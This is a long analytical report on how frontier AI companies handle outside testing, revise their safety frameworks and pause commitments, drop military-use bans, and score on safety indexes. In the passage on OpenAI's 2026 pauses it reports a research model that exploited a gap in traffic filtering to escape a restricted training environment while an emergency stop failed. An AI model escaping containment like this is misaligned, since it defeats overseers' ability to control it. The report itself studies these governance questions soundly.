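Governments also began testing models after 2023. The American and British AI safety institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, published an overview of that institute's biology results, in which o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings, so even a tester with no commercial tie to the company may not make all its results public.

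OpenAI then gave some outside groups deeper access, including early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. The British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, also saw OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. OpenAI switched off particular protections so that the institute could test the others separately. In penetration testing terms, this was a move from black-box towards white-box testing.

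The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies six questions about outside testing. Five of the nine replied, and the table combines their replies with what they had published. The Institute could not verify the answers.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, others | No refusal training or filters | 2–3 weeks | Findings from before release need OpenAI's approval |
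| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK government institute | Unreleased versions, with full reasoning for some tests | Not stated | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | 2–3 weeks | Google publishes a summary and has the final say over it |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, others | No refusal training or filters | Not stated | Not stated |
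| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | – | – | – |

Despite its long system cards, Anthropic gave less detail about its testers' terms than OpenAI did. OpenAI was also candid about money, listing only the two government institutes and METR as testers with no financial ties to it. It said it pays some of the others but never makes payment depend on the result, and Google gave a similar assurance. Paying testers is hard to avoid when the work takes skilled people several weeks. The greater weakness is that the same few organisations depend on several labs for access and income. Apollo, for example, appears in three rows of the table. A tester who embarrassed one client would have to consider how its other clients might react.

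There may also be too few outside testers. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, citing limited capacity and a longer project already under way with OpenAI. Outsiders run extra tests, but the Institute found no company that had published an independent review of whether it ran its own dangerous-capability tests properly.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argued that testing a finished model just before launch comes too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while staff use a model internally, long before release. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by sending questions to a model. OpenAI told the Institute that the outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after it had deployed the model widely inside the company, while Meta's outside tests finished before wide internal deployment.

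After the July break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended in September that such assessments run continuously, with detailed reports at least quarterly. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo agreed to send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

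NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

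By 4 December Apollo was complaining about its limited access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes its head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI may also remove confidential material from the final report. These limits look like decoupling, but Apollo negotiated the right to describe them in public and is using it. A company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny would have done better to refuse that clause. Outsiders now see considerably more than the GPT-4 testers of 2022 probably did, but they still publish what they learn before a release largely on the company's terms.

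### What later entrants have published

xAI has taken up part of the practice. Its card for Grok 4.1 reports tests of biological and chemical knowledge, hacking and deception, some of them on a version without safeguards, and it admits that both deception and manipulation had increased. It gives no results on automating AI research, assigns the model no risk level and names no outside tester. xAI sent no answer to the 2026 survey, though it had taken part in the previous one.

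The Institute found no dangerous-capability tests in the flagship documents of DeepSeek (V4), Alibaba (Qwen 3.5 Max) or Mistral (Mistral Large 3), and no public mention of outside testing before release. DeepSeek did publish safety tests in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, which compared the model with Western rivals on its tendency to give harmful answers. The paper rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher with DeepSeek's separate risk controls switched on. People who download R1 have to supply such controls themselves, so the lower rating applies to them by default. The Institute also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

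Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find flaws in real software, and presented the score as an achievement. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Opus 4.7 as part of its risk assessment, treating a high score as a possible reason for caution. If later entrants inherit the tests without using them to assess risk, a count of published results will overstate how far testing for risk has spread.

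Chinese companies do run tests they don't publish. National rules require them to assess a public chatbot's security and file it with the authorities, and a technical standard sets out the method. But the Institute found no binding national rule on the severe risks that concern the first labs, so these assessments probably provide little information about biological weapons or loss of control. Published records can't show how much additional private testing DeepSeek or Alibaba does.

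Meta is the clearest case of the practice spreading. Its 2026 report on Muse Spark covers biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, and concludes that without safeguards the model would meet Meta's "high risk" threshold for biological and chemical dangers. Meta and xAI are both rich American companies, so resources cannot explain the difference between them. The practice may have spread through outside testers. Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio work for both Meta and OpenAI and presumably bring similar methods to each client, as the theory of normative pressure would predict. Meta also has a team with "Preparedness" in its name, the word OpenAI chose in 2023 for its own work on catastrophic risks, which is weak evidence that Meta borrowed from OpenAI.

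## Safety pledges: comparisons of successive versions

Testing a model for dangerous abilities helps only if the company acts on the results, and its safety framework is meant to ensure that it does. Companies usually publish a new version when they change their framework, so researchers can compare their promises over time. These comparisons are good evidence of what a company will commit to in public, but weaker evidence of what its staff do, because many of the promises concern situations that have not arisen.

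### How one policy became a model

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) thanked Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (later METR) for developing the general approach and advising on the details. Christiano had previously worked on alignment at OpenAI, so this idea also came from the small circle of people around the first labs.

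Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed its own models at level 2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe, which it defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A level 3 model would either substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger security against theft and stronger safeguards on use. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to write tests for it before training a level 3 model.

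Anthropic's firmest promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety rules. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt something similar.

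OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed their adoption of such frameworks among its policy's successes and wrote that both labs had followed "within a few months". The short gaps suggest imitation. But the British government was also asking companies for such policies and METR was promoting the idea, so both labs might have written frameworks without Anthropic's example.

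The British and South Korean governments then spread the practice beyond the first labs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed commitments that the two governments had organised. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy" the model. The signatories included xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Within eight months of Anthropic's conditional pause, much of the industry had publicly promised a version of it.

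Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories published safety frameworks, as did two later signatories, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic. METR compared these twelve companies in December 2025, a group that does not include Mistral, Z.ai or IBM. Four of the twelve gave no conditions for halting development, which was the strongest part of the Seoul promise.

### What changed between versions

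The most detailed comparison is Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could still be found, along with any explanations the companies had published for their changes. Seven of the companies had issued at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced twelve pairs of consecutive versions in full.

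Zhu looked for each commitment from the older version in the newer one and recorded whether it had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or to a section of recommendations. A change counted only if it altered what the company had bound itself to do. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, as did dropping a required test, but rewording a sentence at the same strength did not. Zhu then listed the new commitments. The comparison covered 710 commitments.

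Of the commitments in the older versions, 231 stayed the same and 306 changed. Of those that changed, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere, and 76 became stronger. Companies also added 173 commitments. The table totals Zhu's figures for each company. Its last column gives the share of all changes, including additions, that a reader could not clearly identify from the company's explanation.

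| Company | Changed commitments that became weaker, disappeared or moved | New commitments | Changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 of 117 (88%) | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI | 30 of 32 (94%) | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 23 of 39 (59%) | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 11 of 24 (46%) | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 9 of 13 (69%) | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 | 71% |
| xAI | 43 of 66 (65%) | 22 | No explanation published |
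| All | 230 of 306 (75%) | 173 | 64% |

Some revisions weakened commitments by removing a number that outsiders could have checked. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration in AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It later replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates" and said it had sharpened its definitions. xAI had promised that its models would give dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test, a lenient standard, but in June 2026 it replaced the figure with a general statement about acceptable risk. Microsoft kept a fixed interval between reviews of its framework but lengthened it from six months to twelve.

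The figure of 75% overstates the retreat in one respect, because it leaves out new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, companies strengthened or added 249 commitments and weakened or removed 230. But these totals give every commitment equal weight, and a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a deleted promise to stop training. A third of the additions also come from a single revision by Meta. Zhu's decision to count commitments that became both stronger and weaker as weakened makes less difference. Excluding them lowers the 75% figure to 70%.

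The pattern has exceptions. Most changes strengthened the pledges in Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 (10 of 16), Meta's 2026 revision (13 of 24) and a small xAI update at the end of 2025 (3 of 4). Two of these revisions date from 2026, so the industry was not all moving in one direction.

In the first labs' frameworks, 83% of the changes weakened the pledges, compared with 63% in the other four companies' frameworks. Imprinting theory predicts the opposite. However, the first labs had made more demanding promises, so they had more room to weaken them. A company that had promised only that it "may" do something could hardly make that promise weaker. The comparison shows that the first labs weakened their own earlier pledges, but not that their frameworks became weaker than the other companies'.

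### What companies announced

Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn about each change. Six of the seven companies published an explanation, for a total of 392 changes. The explanations gave no hint of 30% of these changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. For instance, a company might say that it had made its requirements "less prescriptive" without saying which ones.

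Companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Vague descriptions account for most of this gap. Companies described 37% of weakenings only vaguely, compared with 22% of strengthenings, but left out similar shares of each altogether (33% and 30%). Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling but draws no conclusion about motive, because the people who write a list of changes may be more interested in what they have added.

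Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five revisions of its safety policy, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Readers could not clearly identify 58 of that revision's 86 changes from the long announcement. One change the announcement left out was the end of a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Laws in California and the European Union now require companies to explain their revisions, though not in as much detail as a marked-up copy provides.

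The main weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human coder, and the others were all Claude models. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, spot-checked the rest, and later re-examined 249 rows where repeated runs had produced disagreements. The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but less well on whether the company had announced the change, where two of them fell below the level of agreement that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The findings about how commitments changed are therefore more reliable than the findings about whether companies announced the changes. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis being tested and settled the disputes, so a second person might have classified some changes differently. It is also a little awkward that Anthropic's models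 judged Anthropic's policy, although the results were unfavorable to the company.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The pause commitment is the best candidate for a single commitment that matters more than dozens of others. Anthropic itself singled it out from the rest of the policy, and pausing would cost a company more than keeping any other promise in these documents.

| Date | Version | Anthropic's position on pausing |
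|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | It will pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind. It might loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | It will not train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but may use interim measures. It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
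| February 2026 | 3.0 | It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or until it matches its competitors if all of them have strong safeguards |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | As in 3.0, with a statement that it remains free to pause in other cases |

Anthropic's commitment to pause began to weaken well before the company announced that it was giving it up. Version 2.0 replaced the general promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if Anthropic could not put level 3 safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this in the company's list of changes, which said Anthropic was maintaining its commitment. That description was partly fair, because until 2026 Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model matched one that needed level 3 security and the security was not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also opened with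 a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy separated measures the company would take whatever its rivals did from recommendations for the whole industry, which it could not promise to follow alone. These recommendations included some of its former commitments, such as protecting its models from theft by government hackers.

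Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved hard to apply, because models passed quick tests of biological knowledge while slower, better studies gave ambiguous results. Second, American politics had moved away from safety and towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more powerful models by itself. The think tank RAND had judged the highest standard of security "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

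Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the costly restraint in the second payoff table above, except that Anthropic argues the world would also be worse off if it paused alone.

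Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". Like the players in Weber's game who lowered their choices before newcomers arrived, it was changing its rules in advance, because it expected rivals to go ahead without strong safeguards. Dario Amodei, who had launched the original policy, was still chief executive, so the decision can't be put down to new management either.

### Promises that came due

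Anthropic changed several of its promises around the time they would have become difficult to keep. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 it withdrew the promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below. Two months later it activated level 3 safeguards for the first time, without having fully defined level 4. That month it also stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand attacks by employees with sophisticated skills.

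Under the old policy's threshold for AI research, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to produce an affirmative case, meaning an argument that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the requirement for an affirmative case.

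Each change had a plausible reason. Rushed tests can be worse than later ones, and thresholds written in 2023 were certain to need revision. Anthropic also kept its most expensive promise to date by building and running the level 3 safeguards, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although the model had not crossed the threshold. Even so, a rule that changes whenever it is about to apply constrains a company much less than its text suggests. This pattern roughly fits Oliver's theory, which predicts that practices come under pressure as their cost rises.

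### Objections and later versions

Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI began their assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because doing so under the old promise would have done more damage to its reputation. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report that concludes that risk is too high and justifies deployment anyway would attract much less attention.

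They also thought the change had damaged trust. The exceptions for reckless rivals meant the commitment had always been conditional, but many people had understood it as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now use the change as an excuse. If collective action was the real problem, they thought, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

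Williams and Freund defended the policy by comparing Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception for rivals, which would have given it a reason to understate the danger of its own models. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer something in return. Anthropic replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which also covers models used only inside the company when they pose significant extra risk. It did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost.

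Much of this defence depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which Williams and Freund already thought unlikely. If they were right, the commitment was no longer a real restraint before February 2026, and removing it made the document more accurate. Otherwise, the change removed a restraint that no amount of reporting could replace. Nobody outside the company can know, because Anthropic never announced a pause under the old rule.

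Later versions changed less. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy did not cover, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) revised the AI research threshold again, so that a model would not cross it if the overall pace of AI progress was steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. In the same version, Anthropic cut access to complete risk reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the high sensitivity of some of the information.

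### Clauses about rivals

In 2023 Anthropic warned against judging its models by other companies' standards. In a footnote to its first policy, it said it would measure risk against a world without rival language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Under this approach, dangers that other companies had already created would not justify adding to them.

Exceptions for rivals' behaviour have since spread among the first labs. Anthropic widened its own in October 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable protection. Before using the clause, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had really changed. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI listed the clause among its changes but did not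 list a weaker promise on outside testing. It had previously committed to "continue to enable" external research and government access, and the new version left this to the company's discretion.

Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. When deciding whether to deploy a model, the company could consider marginal risk, meaning the risk the model would add to that already posed by competitors' models. Version 3.0 also replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible for a decision.

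Meta's main change did not depend on its rivals. For models above its "high" risk threshold, it changed the stated response from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and included this in its list of changes. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old version also called for reducing the risk to a moderate level, and the new one requires strong extra evidence that the safeguards will resist attack. Still, the default changed from withholding a model to releasing it with safeguards. The new rule would soon apply to Muse Spark, which met the threshold without safeguards.

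The exceptions therefore spread along much the same path as the frameworks, from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Google DeepMind. Imitation may explain this, but so may shared incentives. A lab that expected a newcomer to release a dangerous model without safeguards had a reason to add an exception even if no other lab had done so. The clauses also make the frameworks depend on each other, since a single careless release could allow several labs to loosen theirs at once. No lab has announced using such a clause.

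### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, OpenAI announced a pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities.

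OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause at the critical threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The August pause is therefore one of the few cases in which a company met the condition in its pledge and then did roughly what it had promised. The pause was partial, since smaller training runs continued, and it is unclear whether the pledge or the embarrassment of the attack mattered more. Still, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used, and staff had to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

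Anthropic did not follow, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report, one of the documents it had introduced in place of the pause commitment. Anthropic's position is reasonable if the report was right, since its rule had always been to pause only when safeguards were inadequate. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, one of the weaknesses Williams and Freund had identified.

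A second pause came within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in internet traffic filtering and escaped a restricted training environment, and that an emergency stop failed. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

During this pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

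OpenAI then turned some of these intentions into rules. In October it stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the use of safety cases and requires a review before staff can use a research model and another before release. The company also described a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). These rules cover more of the training process than the original frameworks, which mostly dealt with tests and release.

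The contrast with Anthropic shows how poorly a written pledge can predict behaviour. Anthropic had a pause commitment for 29 months and never announced a pause under it, while OpenAI, which had given itself more freedom in 2025, announced two pauses in about six weeks. But each of OpenAI's pauses followed a failure of its own containment, so they are better evidence of a response to accidents than of a lasting norm of caution. They were also short: one lasted two weeks and the other eleven days. They show that a leading lab can stop briefly and still release a major model soon afterwards, but they reveal little about whether it would accept the open-ended delay that Anthropic had considered unrealistic.

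By the end of 2026, OpenAI was making an argument similar to the one Anthropic had made in February. It proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI has also said that it will work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards whether or not governments support them. The proposal does not define the first limit, so it does not yet commit anyone to stop at a particular point.

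### Bans on military use

The pause commitment addressed a future danger. Several AI companies had also promised not to work on weapons or warfare, a restriction that began to cost them money as soon as militaries wanted to buy their products.

DeepMind's founders reportedly made it a condition of the sale to Google in 2014 that nobody would use their technology for military purposes. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance systems that violated international norms. It removed the list of forbidden uses in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders who had sought the original condition, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies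 and governments should work together to support national security. Research on start-ups suggests that it is not unusual for a founder to help end a founding restriction, as Hassabis did.

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policy, removing its explicit ban on "military and warfare" applications but keeping a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said the rewrite made the rules clearer, and the public learned about the deletion from The Intercept. By the end of the year OpenAI was working with the defence company Anduril on systems to counter drones. Zhu later counted similar cases in safety frameworks, where companies weakened their commitments and announced the changes vaguely.

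Meta kept the ban on military use in the licence for its Llama models, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, which it later extended to some allied countries. A few days before Meta announced the exception, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the army had built a military tool from an older Llama model. The researchers already had the model, so the ban did not stop them.

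Competition between AI companies only partly explains why all three companies retreated within about thirteen months. Governments had become important customers, the war in Ukraine had changed opinions about defence work, and American politicians were describing AI as a contest with China. In Oliver's terms, the change in public expectations had removed much of the agreement that supported the bans. Google's ban had also depended on employee protest, and by 2025 its staff had much less power to force a reversal than in 2018.

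Anthropic is a partial exception. It had allowed some government intelligence work since 2024, but it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026 the Defense Department responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, published the same week, Anthropic had given up its costly pause commitment because rivals might not share it, yet it kept a military restriction that a rival was willing to relax. The military restriction was narrower and applied to a customer's immediate demand rather than to models Anthropic had not yet built.

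## Company scorecards: early signatories and later entrants

Comparing successive versions of a company's pledge shows whether its commitments are getting stronger or weaker, but not whether it does more than its rivals. To compare companies, researchers usually build a scorecard. They choose a standard, break it into questions, search each company's published documents for answers, and convert the answers into a number or a grade.

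Each of those steps takes judgement. In 2023, for example, several AI companies promised the White House that they would work on protecting children. The researchers who later scored that promise gave Meta the point because it had worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on Meta's platforms hides abuse from detection. A stricter scorer could reasonably have given Meta no point.

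### Sixteen companies and the White House

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to red-team their models, share information about dangers, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made audio and images, report publicly on their models, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. The White House set no penalties and created no way to check compliance.

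Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted only documents that the companies published by 31 December 2024. A zero therefore means that the team found no adequate public evidence, which is weaker than finding that a company broke its word, especially since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything.

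The average score was 53%.

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

The totals for Palantir and Scale AI are lower in the paper's text than in its question-by-question results. The table uses the question-by-question results, which match the published averages.

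Eight companies showed that outsiders had red-teamed their models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area in the commitment, including biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias. Those two were also the only companies with agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is useful for marketing regardless of the commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 23%.

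The highest average, 92%, was for labelling audio and images, but it means little, since many companies got full marks because they made no audio or images to label. Without the four labelling questions, the first group's average falls to 64% and the second group's to 37%, widening the gap from 24 points to 28.

### What set the first signatories apart

The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

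The answers to individual questions mostly support them. The first group met 76% of the requirements on public reporting, and the second met 61%. The figures were 57% and 21% on red-teaming, and 71% and 6% on rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Nearly every company describes its models, and the groups differ most on practices that involve searching for flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic were already red-teaming their models before they signed.

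The July text also covered only models more powerful than those already available, and the five examples it named (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2) were all made by companies in the first group. The White House seems to have written down much of what the leading developers were already doing and then asked others to match it. If so, a high score partly measures how closely a company resembled OpenAI in 2023. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the results can't show whether the promise changed anyone's behaviour.

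Inflection signed with the first group but scored 36.7%, below the second group's average, so signing early evidently did not bring good practices with it. The researchers found no evidence that Inflection had red-teamed its models, and four of its 11 points came from the questions about labelling. Only Inflection and Google earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real authority.

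Inflection had eight months to publish evidence between signing and March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The researchers searched for evidence going back to the start of 2023, so their search covered those months. The loss of staff might excuse a lack of evidence from the last nine months of the period, when Inflection was hardly a frontier developer.

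The exception is compatible with Wang and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the scores to existing practices and not to the date of signing. It also makes the date less informative, because the other six early signatories were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, at the time. Those six averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for all the other companies. The Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, and membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks. All six were also still building large general-purpose models, while Salesforce, Adobe and Palantir mainly sold other software. Early signing, Forum membership and continued work on frontier AI overlap so heavily that a sample of seven companies is too small to separate their effects.

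Wealth alone did not produce high scores. Apple and Nvidia had far more money than Anthropic and scored much lower, though Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

The second group also represents the later entrants poorly. It includes IBM, which is older than every other company in the table, and excludes xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which never signed.

### The AI Safety Index

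The Future of Life Institute does grade those five, along with the first labs and Meta, in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that might escape human control), governance, and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and the companies' survey answers.

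Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades in each of the six areas, then averaged the six results, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0. The last column of the table shows whether the company had published its own safety framework.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade | Framework |
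|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F | No |

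The first labs have held the top three places, in the same order, in all three editions. Seven of the eight companies graded in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 scored lower the second time. The first labs lost 0.07 points or less, while the four later entrants lost 0.36 on average, so the gap between the two groups widened from about 1.3 points to 1.6. Only Meta improved, rising from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

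Some of these grade changes reflect which companies answered the survey, since returning it is itself one of the indicators. xAI stopped answering after the Winter 2025 edition, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Meta began answering, and its grade in that area rose from D- to D+. Z.ai answered both times and still fell, so participation can't explain all of the changes.

The scores at the bottom are also unstable. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and rose by another 50% by the following June, but its practices are unlikely to have improved that much. The institute had changed the panel and added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and reviewers with few documents to read probably rely more on general impressions. The gap of more than a point between Google DeepMind and every later entrant is worth interpreting, but a difference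 of a few tenths between DeepSeek and xAI is not.

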